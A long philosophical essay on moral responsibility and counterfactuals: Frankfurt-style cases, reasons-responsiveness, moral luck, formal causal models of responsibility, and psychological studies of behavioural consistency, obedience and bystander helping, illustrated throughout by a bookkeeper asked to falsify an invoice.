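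In his example, Black wants Jones to perform a certain action. Black would rather not reveal his intentions, so he waits until Jones is about to make up his mind. If Jones is going to decide on anything else, Black will make him decide as Black wishes, perhaps by hypnosis or by manipulating his brain. But Jones decides for his own reasons to do what Black wants, so Black does nothing.

Cova and Naar's *Do intuitions about Frankfurt-style cases rest on an internalist prejudice?* sets out the argument in steps. Jones would be responsible in an ordinary case without Black. This case differs only in Black's presence, which makes no significant difference to Jones's responsibility because Black never intervenes. So Jones is responsible here too. But he could not have done otherwise, because Black would have stopped him, so the principle that responsibility requires the ability to do otherwise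 is false.

Suppose, similarly, that the manager had hidden a device in the bookkeeper's brain that would have made her falsify the invoice if she had been about to refuse. She falsifies it without any help from the device, so the device seems to give her no excuse. But we can't learn about her by asking what she would have done with an auditor present, because the device would have made even the most honest bookkeeper falsify the invoice. Like a mask or a fink, the device keeps any disposition to refuse from showing in what she does. We have to ask instead how she would have responded without it.

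### Is some alternative always left?

Critics have asked how Black knows what Jones is about to decide. If some earlier sign guarantees the decision, the example assumes that prior causes determine what Jones does, and an incompatibilist will not agree that he is responsible. If the sign does not guarantee it, Jones might show the sign and then decide the other way, so he had an alternative. David Widerker, Robert Kane and Carl Ginet have made this objection.

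Derk Pereboom gives a case that is harder to attack in this way. Connie is in a voting booth and is undecided. To vote Democratic, she would first have to think deeply about a certain policy, and even then she might not. A neuroscientist has put a chip in her brain and would use it to make her vote Republican if she began to think deeply about the policy. She doesn't think about it, and she votes Republican on her own. The example does not assume that anything determined her vote, but she still could not have voted Democratic.

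Connie could still have thought about the policy. Fischer (2006), in *The Free Will Revolution (Continued)*, argues that very slight alternatives cannot be what makes someone responsible. He imagines a person who has no alternatives and supposes, for the sake of argument, that this is why the person is not responsible. He then adds that the person might have involuntarily blushed or furrowed his brow, which would have led a neurosurgeon to step in. Fischer thinks it would be like alchemy if adding a possible blush made the person responsible. William Rowe complained that Fischer was merely stipulating which alternatives count, and Fischer concedes that he has no decisive argument. His point is persuasive about blushes but less so about Connie, because people can deliberately think hard about a policy, and we sometimes blame them for not doing so.

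Neil Levy objects instead to the assumption that a bystander who does nothing makes no difference to responsibility. In his example, Jillian sees a child drowning. She is a good swimmer, but she has a phobia of deep water and without help would panic if she tried to reach the child. A neurosurgeon has secretly given her a chip that he would use to calm her fear if she decided to attempt the rescue. She doesn't try, and the child drowns. Levy holds that she is responsible for the death because she could have saved the child, and that she would not have been responsible without the neurosurgeon. If a bystander can give someone a capacity that responsibility depends on, perhaps Black's presence can take one away.

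Cova and Naar agree that Jillian gains the capacity to save the child, but reply that Frankfurt's argument already allows bystanders to change what people can do, since Black removes Jones's ability to do otherwise. The important question is which capacities a person needs to be responsible. Jillian needs the capacity to reach the child to be responsible for failing to save him, but not to be responsible for walking along the beach. Responsibility always requires the capacity to respond to reasons, however, and Black's waiting in the background does not seem to damage that capacity in Jones.

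### Responding to reasons

Fischer distinguishes regulative control, which requires real access to alternatives, from guidance control, which an agent has when she directs her behaviour in a certain way, whether or not she had alternatives. He thinks responsibility requires only guidance control. Counterfactuals still matter to guidance control because we can learn about the process that actually produced an act by considering other possible situations, much as we can learn that a packed glass is fragile by considering what would happen to it unpacked. The agent need not have been able to bring about those situations.

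John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza developed this idea in their book *Responsibility and Control* (1998). They call the process that leads to an action, such as ordinary deliberation, its mechanism. On their account, an agent has guidance control when she acts from a mechanism that is her own and that responds to reasons. Responding to reasons involves both receptivity, the capacity to recognise them, and reactivity, the capacity to choose and act on them. If the bookkeeper sees that a client will lose money and that this is a reason to refuse, she is receptive to it. If she refuses because of it, she also reacts to it.

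Fischer and Ravizza considered three standards for how much of each an agent needs to be responsible. All three hold the mechanism fixed and concern scenarios in which the agent has sufficient reason to do otherwise.

| Standard | What the agent must do in those scenarios | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Recognise the reason and act on it in the closest scenario | Excuses people who knowingly do wrong |
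| Weak | Recognise a reason and act on it in at least one scenario | Includes people who respond only to bizarre reasons |
| Moderate | Recognise reasons regularly, in an intelligible pattern, and act on one in at least one scenario | Requires very little reactivity |

The strong standard is too demanding. The bookkeeper had sufficient reason to refuse, knew it, and falsified the invoice anyway. The closest scenario in which she has sufficient reason to refuse is therefore the actual one, so she fails the standard, as does everyone who acts against their better judgement. The weak standard would count someone as responsive even if they would refuse to falsify an invoice only when it was printed on green paper.

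Fischer and Ravizza settled on the moderate standard. It requires the agent to recognise reasons in a pattern that other people can understand, and some of those reasons must be moral. A bookkeeper who saw a client's loss of a thousand pounds as a reason to refuse, but not a loss of two thousand, would not meet it without some explanation. To meet the requirement of reactivity, however, she only needs to act on a reason in a single scenario.

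They accept this difference because they think reactivity is "all of a piece". They argue that if a mechanism reacts to one sufficient reason to do otherwise, the same kind of mechanism can react to any such reason, including the one the agent actually had. On this view, one of the bookkeeper's ten refusals would be enough to show that she was capable of refusing her manager, provided that it came from the same mechanism that produced the false invoice and that she refused because she had good reason to. The attributor would not need a representative record or an estimate of how often she refuses.

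The inference supports only a claim about what she could have done, not what she would have done with an auditor present, and even the claim about capacity is doubtful. Fischer and Ravizza ask for a pattern of receptivity because receptivity to one reason does not guarantee receptivity to others, so they need to explain why reacting is different. If the capacity to react were all-or-nothing, a single success would show that a person had it. But it might work like physical strength, where lifting ten kilograms does not show that someone can lift a hundred. Fear and craving seem to come in degrees, as do people's efforts to resist them, so the comparison with strength is at least as natural as the all-or-nothing view.

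### The man who would leave home only for a fire

Alfred Mele uses this weakness to construct a counterexample. Fred's agoraphobia is so severe that he has not left his house in ten years, despite his family's incentives and attempts to persuade him. He misses his daughter's wedding. But Fred is even more afraid of raging fires than of going out, and if his house had been on fire that day, he would have left and gone to the wedding. He seems to meet the moderate standard, since he understands his reasons for going and would act on a reason to leave in at least one scenario. Mele doubts that Fred is responsible for staying in, assuming that he is not responsible for having the phobia.

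Fischer and Ravizza (2000), in *Replies*, accept that their theory makes Fred responsible, but deny that this makes him blameworthy. People can be responsible for morally neutral acts, so responsibility does not imply blame. Fred's urge to stay in is strong but not irresistible, which they think makes him importantly different from someone whose urge is irresistible, or whose brain someone else is controlling. They would not blame Fred for missing the wedding, and they suggest that the drastic incentive he needed could help explain why.

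This reply protects the theory by moving the difficulty to the question of blame. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* points out that philosophers have given blame far more attention than praise, partly because they often take blameworthiness to make a person liable to sanctions. If Fred's family want to know whether they may fairly resent his absence, hearing that he was responsible in a sense that leaves this open doesn't help them much. They would have to ask how he would respond to a range of ordinary reasons, such as a promise to his daughter or a doctor's offer to go with him. A theory of blame that uses those answers needs much more evidence about what he would have done than a single scenario with a fire provides.

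Fischer later said that he could accept a stricter test. He describes spheres of responsiveness, and the outer ones may not involve enough responsiveness for responsibility. The fire presumably belongs to an outer sphere. He also says that a person who can react to any reason may find it very difficult to do so in a particular context. This makes the claim about reactivity easier to believe but less useful. He does not say where the boundary lies between enough responsiveness and too little. It might depend on how similar the scenarios are to the actual one, or on how many there are. These two criteria could lead to different verdicts on someone who would go out only for one particular friend.

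On this account, how a mechanism would respond does not alone settle whether an agent is responsible, because the mechanism must also be the agent's own. Fischer and Ravizza originally required the agent to see himself as a fair target for attitudes such as resentment and gratitude. Mele objected with the case of Phil, a considerate man who has decided that nobody is truly responsible for anything. Under this requirement Phil is not responsible while Fred is, which Mele thought was the wrong way round. Fischer has said he is willing to consider dropping the requirement.

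Responsibility also depends on how a person came to be in their condition. Two people may be equally unable to respond to reasons because they are drunk, yet Fischer and Ravizza may hold only one of them responsible because of how they became drunk. If the bookkeeper drank before signing the invoice, the attributor has to know both what she would have done while drunk and how she came to be drunk.

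### Rare errors by a reliable agent

In *The Fallibility Paradox* (2019), Chandra Sripada finds a similar difficulty in someone who responds to reasons almost perfectly, unlike Fred, who hardly responds to them at all. Fei performs a thousand trials of the Stroop task, in which a person sees the name of a colour, often printed in ink of a different colour, and has to respond to either the word or the ink colour while ignoring the other. She is deeply committed to doing her best, tries equally hard throughout, and gets 996 trials right.

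Subjects in this task usually make errors on about 5 to 10 per cent of the trials where the word doesn't match the ink colour. Rewards for accuracy reduce the error rate, though very large rewards can make people perform worse, and almost nobody completes a long experiment without an error. If Fei has a 0.4 per cent chance of error on each trial and the trials are independent, her chance of completing all thousand without an error is about 1.8 per cent.

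Sripada assumes that the same mechanism produces all of Fei's responses. This mechanism is extremely reliable, so she is responsive to reasons on every trial, including the four she gets wrong. If the other conditions for responsibility hold, the theory implies that she is responsible for those four errors. Sripada finds this very hard to believe, because Fei is powerless to prevent rare errors.

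A defender might say that a different mechanism operates when Fei makes a mistake. Sripada answers with models of how people perform the task. In one of them, attention pushes a gradually developing response towards the correct answer, while random noise pushes it either way. The response usually ends up correct, but occasionally the noise carries it to the wrong answer, so the same process produces both outcomes. We could still divide this process in two by asking which responses expressed Fei's goals and values, but Sripada thinks this would turn the view into a different theory.

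Requiring more reactivity does not help, since Fei would pass any standard short of perfection. Some philosophers ask whether the agent as a whole, rather than a mechanism, responds to reasons, but Fei as a whole is just as reliable. One could also reply, as with Fred, that she is responsible for the errors without being blameworthy. That verdict about blame is plausible, but responsibility then has an even smaller role.

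A more promising reply separates the whole series from any single trial. Fei is nearly certain to make some error, but she may still have been able to avoid the one she made on trial 412. The same applies to the bookkeeper, who would probably refuse any given request but probably not all thousand. Still, Fei was already trying as hard as she could on trial 412, so it is unclear what the defender thinks she should have done differently.

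Sripada is more sympathetic to the view that people are responsible for acts that express what they value. Fei's errors conflict with what she values, so on this view she is not responsible for them. A bookkeeper who types a wrong figure by accident is like Fei, but one who gives in to her manager for a share of the money is not, even if both enter false figures equally often. Their failure rates don't distinguish them, and an AI agent's failure rate doesn't show whether its rare false invoices are more like the accident or the bribe, if the comparison applies to it at all.

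### Choosing the mechanism

These verdicts depend on what counts as the same mechanism, and as Sripada points out, Fischer says very little about how to decide that. Suppose there are a hundred nearby scenarios in which the bookkeeper has sufficient reason to refuse. In sixty of them she is calm, and she refuses in fifty-seven. In the other forty she is afraid of her manager, and she refuses in two. If the mechanism is her deliberation, whether calm or frightened, she refuses in 59 per cent of the scenarios. If it is deliberation under fear of her manager, she refuses in 5 per cent. She passes the moderate standard either way, because one refusal is enough, but a stricter standard could make her responsible under one description and not the other.

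If we describe the mechanism behind an action in great detail, everyone counts as unresponsive to reasons. With all her thoughts and motives held fixed, the bookkeeper will presumably do the same thing in every scenario. A very broad description, such as "her brain", includes scenarios in which she is asleep or someone is stimulating her neurons. Fischer and Ravizza need something in between. They have to treat Black's intervention as a different mechanism from Jones's own deliberation, because otherwise Jones would count as unresponsive. They also have to say that Fred's mechanism would still be operating if the house were on fire. If panic would replace his ordinary decision-making in a fire, then the fire scenario shows nothing about why he stayed in.

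Considering the whole agent avoids this choice, but brings back a problem that considering mechanisms solved. With Black standing by, Jones as a whole would not do otherwise for any reason. Someone who prefers the agent-based view has to explain why we may ignore Black when we ask what Jones is like.

For the AI agent, the mechanism might be the language model alone, the model together with the developer's instructions, or the whole system, including a filter that blocks suspicious entries. The whole system may refuse in nearly every scenario while the model without the filter complies in most of them. Someone deciding whether to trust the firm's books will probably ask about the system, while someone investigating what produced a particular false invoice may need to ask about the model.

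### Ill will, and being held to account

According to quality-of-will theories, blame responds to the attitude a person's action expresses, such as malice or indifference to others. These theories owe much to P. F. Strawson, who called resentment, gratitude and similar feelings reactive attitudes. On this view, the bookkeeper is to blame if she falsified the invoice because she did not care about the people who would lose money, even if we have no idea what she would have done with an auditor present.

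Frankfurt revised his own principle in a related way, proposing that a person is not responsible for an act if he did it only because he could not have done otherwise. This condition concerns why the person actually acted, so Black's unused plans are irrelevant to it.

An attributor may still use counterfactuals to identify an agent's attitude. A frightened bookkeeper and an indifferent one may write the same invoice and give the same excuse. To tell them apart, we might ask whether a bookkeeper would have refused if the manager had made no threat, or had asked by email. The answer is evidence of her motive, but other evidence may serve as well. If she had written to a friend that she enjoyed cheating the client, we could blame her without settling the auditor question. The theory therefore makes blame depend less on counterfactual judgements, though perhaps not much less in ordinary cases,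 where there is no such letter.

Victoria McGeer and Philip Pettit also think a responsible agent is responsive to reasons, but they include in this capacity a sensitivity to the expectations of other people who may hold her to account. They argue that holding her responsible helps to develop and sustain the capacity. When a colleague tells the bookkeeper that she could have refused, he is partly encouraging her to be someone who can refuse.

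Suppose she would have refused if an auditor had been present. McGeer and Pettit can treat her sensitivity to the auditor as part of the capacity that makes her responsible, provided she is responding to what he could reasonably expect of her and not just to a threat. A critic might instead conclude that she is not really honest and only fears being caught.

Their account also makes later evidence hard to interpret. Suppose colleagues blame the bookkeeper and she refuses the manager's next request. She may have been capable of refusing all along, or their blame may have given her the capacity. One could care only about how people respond to criticism over time, which we can observe. But that would not tell us whether she was able to refuse on the afternoon in question, which anyone who blames her for that afternoon presumably wants to know.

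### Blame for what someone would have done

Suppose a second bookkeeper at the firm would have falsified the invoice just as freely, but the manager asked the first because her office was nearer. Philosophers call this circumstantial moral luck, meaning luck in the situations people face. Michael Zimmerman argues that it makes no difference to how much blame a person deserves. In his view, the first bookkeeper is to blame for more things, because she falsified an invoice and the second did not, but the second is just as blameworthy because of what she would freely have done.

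On Zimmerman's view, what the second bookkeeper would have done makes her blameworthy, rather than only being evidence of her motives or capacities, so the grounding objection is much more serious. If Adams was right that nothing makes it true that a free agent would have done a particular thing, then nothing makes her as blameworthy as the first bookkeeper. Perhaps she would only probably have falsified the invoice, but then Zimmerman's defenders would have to say whether a 70 per cent chance of doing so makes her 70 per cent as blameworthy, wholly blameworthy or not blameworthy at all.

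It is also hard to decide which possible situations should count. Almost everyone would do something terrible in some possible situation, so if all of them count, people may differ very little in how much blame they deserve. Counting only situations that could easily have arisen avoids this problem, but whether someone is asked to commit fraud is a matter of luck, however likely it was. Someone who objects to luck affecting blame may therefore see no reason for the restriction.

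Adam Piovarchy asks instead about the person doing the blaming. He discusses the obedience experiments, in which many ordinary participants followed orders to give what they believed were painful electric shocks. He accepts that those participants were blameworthy, but argues that most of us would have obeyed too and therefore lack the standing to blame them. Standing is the entitlement to blame someone, and people commonly think that hypocrites lose it. Piovarchy argues that someone who would have done the same is not committed enough to the value she accuses the other person of violating.

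If he is right, a colleague who wants to blame the bookkeeper must also judge what he himself would have done. He may never have faced such a request, and he has an obvious motive for believing that he would have refused. The argument is weaker for people who sincerely hold a value but sometimes fail to live up to it. A man who admits that he might well have given in could still object to the fraud without obviously being a hypocrite. Even if the colleague lacks standing to blame the bookkeeper, the bookkeeper is no less blameworthy.

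### Computing responsibility from a causal model

Some researchers define responsibility formally, so that a computer could determine it. In *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, Beckers (2023) sets three conditions for an agent to be responsible for an outcome: the agent controlled the action, the action caused the outcome, and the agent believed that another action would have let it avoid responsibility for the outcome. He avoids disputes about control by assuming that an AI system has control whenever its program runs correctly. The bookkeeper's critics and defenders could not agree to assume this kind of control in her case.

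The other two conditions use a causal model, a set of variables with equations that give the value of each variable in terms of others. To find out what would have happened, we set one variable to a new value, keep the remaining equations unchanged, and solve again. Beckers discusses two assassins whose bullets pierce a victim's heart at the same moment. The victim dies if either assassin shoots, so neither could have prevented the death by holding fire. A standard test still counts each assassin's shot as a cause. It defines a cause as a necessary element of a set of conditions sufficient for the effect, and each shot is sufficient by itself.

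Definitions differ over what the assassins should have believed. Suppose each is certain that the other will shoot. If an agent must minimise only the probability of the outcome, neither assassin fails, because the victim will die anyway, but if an agent must minimise the probability of causing the outcome, both fail. Beckers gives priority to the probability of the outcome, but also asks agents to minimise the probability of causing it where they can. An assassin who shoots fails this test, because not shooting would have made him less likely to cause the death without making the death more likely.

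This is hard to apply to the bookkeeper because nobody knows the equations that describe her behaviour. Hypothesis B was that she refuses only when she believes somebody is watching, and hypothesis C was that she refuses junior colleagues but gives in to her manager. Both are easy to write as models of what she does when someone asks for a false invoice. Let F be 1 if she falsifies it, W be 1 if she believes she is being watched, and M be 1 if the manager is asking. Then B is F = 1 − W, and C is F = M.

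| Occasion | W | M | F if B is true | F if C is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The ten earlier requests | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The manager's request that afternoon | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The same request with an auditor present | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Solving the equations is trivial once we have chosen a model, but it doesn't help us choose between these two models. Beckers represents an agent's uncertainty by assigning probabilities to different models, and an attributor could do the same. If she thought B and C equally likely, and considered no other hypothesis, she would conclude that there was a 50 per cent chance the bookkeeper would have refused.

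Other formal methods divide responsibility among several agents. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) considers two autonomous vehicles approaching a snowy junction. If neither brakes, they crash. Braking has a 0.2 chance of failing to stop the first vehicle and a 0.6 chance of failing to stop the second. Suppose that neither brakes.

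The method compares what happened with the lowest chance of a crash that the vehicles could have achieved. If both had braked, the chance would have been 0.2 × 0.6, or 0.12. It would have been 0.2 if only the first had braked, and 0.6 if only the second had. Mu and Najib calculate how much each vehicle's failure to brake adds to the chance of a crash if the other brakes and if it doesn't, and average the two results. This is the Shapley value, a standard way of dividing a total among contributors. The first vehicle's share is ½(0.6 − 0.12) + ½(1 − 0.2) = 0.64, and the second's is ½(0.2 − 0.12) + ½(1 − 0.6) = 0.24. The first has the larger share because it was better able to stop. The shares add up to 0.88. The remaining 0.12 belongs to neither vehicle because it is the chance that they would have crashed even if both had braked.

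The method measures one vehicle's contribution by assuming that the other does whatever makes a crash least likely. This counterfactual is about what the other vehicle could have done, rather than what either vehicle would have done. Mu and Najib say they are not trying to formalise moral responsibility, and the shares are best understood as measures of avoidable contribution to the risk.

The shares also depend on the chances in the model. If the second vehicle's chance of failing to stop were 0.2 instead of 0.6, both vehicles would have a share of 0.48. The first vehicle's share would fall by a quarter and the second's would double, although both had behaved as before. The chances in the example are stipulated, but after a real crash somebody would have to estimate them from how the vehicles had braked on similar roads.

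## Records and experiments on human conduct, and how observers read them

We judge people largely by how they have behaved before. A firm that wants to know whether its bookkeeper would have refused a request if an auditor had been present will probably start with her record. The value of that record depends on how consistently people behave across situations, which psychologists have been measuring since the 1920s. Psychologists have also run experiments that change a situation and count how many people then act differently. Both kinds of research reveal more about people in general than about what one person would have done on a particular occasion.

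### How consistent people are

In the 1920s, Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave thousands of American schoolchildren chances to cheat, lie and steal when the children thought nobody would find out. Children who cheated on a test were only slightly more likely than others to take money, a weaker link than we would expect if honesty were one fixed quality. The correlation between one kind of honest behaviour and another averaged a little over 0.2, where 0 means the two are unrelated and 1 means each predicts the other perfectly.

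Walter Mischel reviewed this and later research in his book *Personality and Assessment* (1968). Fleeson reports in *Moving Personality Beyond the Person-Situation Debate* (2004) that Mischel consistently found correlations between behaviour in different situations no higher than about 0.3 to 0.4. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation it accounts for, so even 0.4 leaves 84% of the variation in the second situation unexplained. Psychologists then argued for years about whether broad traits such as honesty existed. Mischel complained in 1973 that readers had misread him as denying that people show any consistency.

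### Well-known averages and uncertain acts

Seymour Epstein argued in 1979 that single acts were the wrong thing to measure. What a person does on one occasion depends partly on her mood, how she slept and who happens to be in the room. These influences tend to cancel out over many occasions, and Epstein found that averages of behaviour became more reliable as he included more occasions.

The Spearman-Brown formula describes how quickly this happens. Suppose that the correlation between people's behaviour in any two situations is r, and that we average each person's behaviour over k situations. The reliability of the average is its expected correlation with a second average over k comparable situations:

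kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

If r is 0.2 and k is 20, this is 4 divided by 4.8, or about 0.83. So a correlation between two situations that looks negligible is enough to make an average over twenty situations quite dependable.

A person's next act remains hard to predict. Under the same assumptions, the correlation between a person's average and one new act is the square root of the product of r and the reliability of the average. For twenty situations, that is √(0.2 × 0.83), or about 0.41.

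| Situations in the record | Reliability of the average | Correlation with the next act |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.56 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 0.71 | 0.38 |
| 20 | 0.83 | 0.41 |
| 100 | 0.96 | 0.44 |

The last column can't exceed √0.2, or about 0.45, however long the record, because a longer record averages out the accidents of past occasions but not those of the next one. A long record is therefore more useful to a firm deciding whom to hire, which is mostly interested in average conduct, than to someone asking about a single act, such as what the bookkeeper would have done that afternoon.

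Participants in Fleeson's research carried small computers for a few weeks and used them several times a day to rate from 1 to 7 how well each of five traits, such as extraversion and conscientiousness, described their behaviour at that moment. The typical person's behaviour varied more from one occasion to another than people's averages differed from each other. It varied as much as people's emotions did. Yet people's averages for one week typically had a correlation of around 0.9 with their averages for another.

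The two results are arithmetically consistent. According to *Construal and Contact in Person–Situation Relations*, differences between people account for 18% to 33% of the variation in momentary reports like these. That share is also the expected correlation between two reports picked at random from each person. If people report five times a day, a weekly average covers 35 reports and has a reliability of 0.88 to 0.95 by the Spearman-Brown formula.

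Stable averages may partly reflect people's circumstances, because most people have the same job, colleagues and family from one week to the next. People in these studies also rate themselves. In *Character strength traits, states, and emotional well‐being*, a diary study of 199 people, participants' ratings of their own honesty varied less from day to day than their ratings of most other strengths. But presumably few of them were asked to falsify an invoice during those days, and anyone who did falsify one might not have reported it as dishonest.

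We can sometimes learn more from a record by sorting it by situation than by averaging it. Mischel and his colleagues watched children at a summer treatment camp and noted how each child reacted when another child teased or approached them, or when an adult warned them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Character* (2016), one boy was unlikely to become verbally aggressive when a peer teased him, while another child was more likely to. Mischel described each child by a set of "if… then…" statements, called a behavioural signature, which could stay the same even as the child's behaviour changed from one situation to the next.

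The hypothesis that the bookkeeper refuses junior colleagues but gives in to her manager describes a signature of this kind. If it is correct, her overall refusal rate depends on how often each of them asks, and doesn't show how she responds to either. Mischel also thought that the "if" should describe the situation as the person understands it. Someone might respond defensively to criticism both at the office and at a bowling alley, although an observer would see these as very different places.

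The psychologist John Johnson complained that Mischel's model only relabels beliefs and desires that everybody already knew about. Even if he is right, sorting the record by kind of situation is good practice. But sorting the ten refusals may leave only one or two occasions of each kind, and it doesn't help with kinds of situation that are missing from the record. Psychologists have had to create such situations in order to study them.

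### Obedience and hurry

For *Behavioral Study of Obedience* (1963), Milgram recruited 40 men aged between 20 and 50 from the New Haven area, telling them it was a study of memory and learning. Each man acted as a teacher and was told to give another man, the learner, an electric shock for every wrong answer, moving up one switch each time. The 30 switches ran from 15 to 450 volts, with labels from "Slight Shock" to "Danger: Severe Shock", and the last two were marked only "XXX". The learner was an accountant whom Milgram had trained for the part, and he received no shocks. He pounded on the wall at 300 volts and again at 315, then went silent. The experimenter had four set replies to a teacher's objections, beginning with "Please continue" and ending with "You have no other choice, you must go on."

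None of the 40 men in Milgram's experiment stopped before 300 volts. Five refused to go past 300, four stopped after one more shock, and five stopped between 330 and 375 volts. The other 26, or 65%, continued to 450. Because the sample was small, the 95% confidence interval for that rate runs from about 50% to 78%. Most of the men seem to have believed the shocks were real. When Milgram asked how painful the last few had been, their answers averaged 13.42 on a 14-point scale. Many were obviously distressed, and often sweated, trembled and stuttered as they continued.

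Milgram's 1974 book describes 18 versions of the experiment, according to Scientific American. In an earlier pilot, the learner made no response at all, and almost every teacher went to 450 volts. When the teacher and learner sat in the same room, 40% of teachers went that far. In another version, two experimenters gave contradictory orders at 150 volts, and the teachers stopped there or one switch later.

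Researchers who repeat Milgram's experiment now have to leave out its most distressing part. According to Info Nexus' *The Milgram Obedience Experiment*, Jerry Burger stopped his 2009 version at 150 volts and found that about 70% of participants obeyed up to that point. In a 2017 Polish version that also ended early, Dariusz Doliński and colleagues found that 72 of 80 participants went as far as the procedure allowed.

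People often compare Burger's 70% with Milgram's 65%, but Burger's figure is the share willing to continue past 150 volts, while Milgram's is the share who went to 450. A fairer comparison is with the share who passed 150 volts in Milgram's fifth experiment, in which the learner protested aloud and demanded to be let out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that 80% of participants in that version went to at least 270 volts, so at least 80% must have passed 150. Burger's rate is somewhat lower but still very high. Whether his participants would have gone on to 450 volts is a counterfactual question. About four in five of those who reached 270 volts in Milgram's fifth experiment went on to the end, which suggests that most of Burger's would have too, if they were similar people under similar pressure.

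Darley and Batson (1973), in *From Jerusalem to Jericho*, varied how much of a hurry people were in. They asked students at Princeton Theological Seminary to prepare a short talk and then walk to another building to record it. Some were to talk about the parable of the Good Samaritan, and others about jobs for seminary graduates. An assistant told each student that he was late, that people in the other building were ready for him, or that he had a few minutes to spare. On the way, the student passed a man slumped in a doorway, who coughed twice and groaned.

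The researchers excluded seven students, four of them because they had become suspicious, and analysed the other 40. Of the students with time to spare, 63% offered some kind of help. According to Academy 4SC's *The Good Samaritan Experiment*, the rate was 45% among those who expected to be on time and 10% among those who thought they were late. Neither the topic of the talk nor the students' scores on questionnaires about their religious beliefs made a significant difference to whether they helped, but among those who stopped, the scores were related to the kind of help they gave.

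The groups were small. A mistake in the random assignment put too many students in the middle condition, and the percentages fit groups of 8, 22 and 10. If so, the 10% figure represents one student out of ten, and one more helper would have doubled it. With so few people, the experiment could also easily have missed a real effect of the talk. Other authors repeat the figures without adding to them, as Wills and Van Bavel do in a teaching video. The study is good evidence that hurry reduces helping, but it doesn't reliably show by how much.

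### From group rates to one participant

Suppose a man went to 450 volts with the learner in the next room. The group rates only set limits on how likely he would have been to stop if the learner had been in the same room, as in the invented experiment with 200 bookkeepers.

If the two rates are exact and apply to the same sort of men, then out of every 100 men, 65 would obey with the learner next door and 60 would refuse with the learner in the room. Those numbers add up to 125, so between 25 and 60 men must belong to both groups. The chance that this man, who obeyed with the learner next door, would have stopped with the learner in the room is therefore between 25 in 65 and 60 in 65, or between 38% and 92%. The lower figure is correct if seeing the learner never makes anyone more obedient, which is plausible.

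Anything else we know about the man may narrow the range. If he protested from 300 volts onwards and gave way only at the fourth reply, he was probably easier to stop than a man who pressed the switches calmly. But to estimate how much easier, we would need to know how men who protested like him behave when the learner is in the room.

Group rates are better evidence about how many people a change of situation affects. At least 25 of the 100 men would have obeyed next door and refused in the same room, though we can't identify any of them. If Darley and Batson's rates are right, at least 53% of the seminarians would have helped the man when they had time and walked past him when they were late. Records can easily miss effects like this, because a correlation reflects whether people keep the same ranking. If hurry made every student less helpful by the same amount, their ranking would not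 change.

### The situationist argument

The philosophers Gilbert Harman and John Doris used these experiments to argue that most people lack character traits such as compassion or honesty, as philosophers in Aristotle's tradition understand them. In that tradition, traits are global, meaning that an honest person acts honestly over time in similar situations and also across many different kinds of situations, including those that make honesty difficult.

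Harman and Doris accepted that people have stable tendencies within narrow situations, which Doris called local traits, but denied that most people are consistent across situations. They relied on an experiment in which people heard a bookshelf apparently fall on a woman in the next room. Of those who were alone, 70% tried to help, compared with 7% of those sitting with a stranger who took no notice. In another study, 88% of people who had just found a dime in a phone booth helped somebody pick up dropped papers, compared with 4% of those who had not found one. That study had replication problems, although other researchers have found that good moods make people more helpful.

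The argument depends on what determined whether people helped, not on their behaving badly, since most helped in the favourable conditions. A compassionate person should still be willing to help when a stranger stays in his seat. If most people were compassionate, Harman and Doris reasoned, most would have helped in the unfavourable conditions too, but most did not. They concluded that we are justified in believing that most people lack the traditional virtues and vices, and they considered this a serious problem for Aristotelian ethics.

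Each participant acted only once, and even a compassionate person has lapses, but lapses would explain only a few failures, not these rates. If most people were disposed to help nine times in ten regardless of what a stranger was doing, far more than 7% would have gone to the woman.

A better objection is that some of these differences are morally relevant. The late seminarians had promised to be somewhere, and someone was waiting for them. According to Academy 4SC, Darley and Batson themselves thought conflicting obligations might explain why the students walked on. Some philosophers have suggested that Milgram's participants had compassion, but something like obedience outweighed it. The objection is more convincing for the seminarians, who were late through no fault of their own and saw a man who might only have been drunk. It is hard to see why obedience to a stranger in a grey coat should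 outweigh a man's apparent agony, and if it did for most people, their compassion was not dependable in the way the Aristotelian view requires.

Bystanders seem to behave better outside the laboratory. Philpot and colleagues (2019) studied 219 security-camera recordings of aggression in public places in the Netherlands, South Africa and the United Kingdom. At least one bystander intervened in 90.9% of the incidents, but the average incident had about 16 bystanders, and fewer than four of them intervened. A victim could therefore expect somebody to help, even though any particular bystander probably would not.

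Defenders of Aristotle most often reply that virtue is rare, as Aristotle himself thought, so the experiments don't undermine his ethics. This may save the ethical theory, but it concedes that few people are honest in every situation. If so, the bookkeeper's ten refusals of junior colleagues are weak evidence that she is one of them.

The psychologists John Sabini and Maury Silver argued instead that people in these experiments are confused and afraid of embarrassing themselves, and don't realise how strongly this fear affects them. On their account, people do have standing tendencies, though not virtuous ones. Christian Miller, who wrote the encyclopedia's entry, suggests that most people have mixed traits, which operate across many situations but aren't good enough to be virtues or bad enough to be vices. These proposals are more useful to an attributor than simply denying that character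 exists, because they imply something about new cases. If the bookkeeper gave in because she dreaded an awkward scene with her manager, an auditor might have made it easier for her to refuse, or made the scene more awkward.

### How observers predict and explain conduct

Milgram also tested how well people could predict his results. He gave 14 Yale seniors majoring in psychology a detailed description of the experiment and asked how 100 Americans of various ages and occupations would behave. Their estimates of how many would go to 450 volts ranged from 0 to 3, with an average of 1.2. His colleagues generally thought few people, if any, would go beyond "Very Strong Shock".

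Psychiatrists also underestimated how many participants would obey in Milgram's shock experiments. His *The Perils of Obedience* reports that a group of them predicted most participants would stop at 150 volts, when the learner first demands to be freed. They expected 4% to reach 300 volts and about one in a thousand to give the highest shock. In the version where the learner protested aloud, 65% gave the highest shock.

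All of these forecasters were judging other people, and they knew the procedure in some detail. They seem to have reasoned from what decent people are like, as one might from a good record, and to have underestimated the pressure on a participant when an experimenter insists that he continue. Milgram's results are now famous, so a forecaster today could look them up. That would help in predicting what people do in experiments like his, but not much in predicting what a small firm's bookkeeper would do in a situation nobody has tested.

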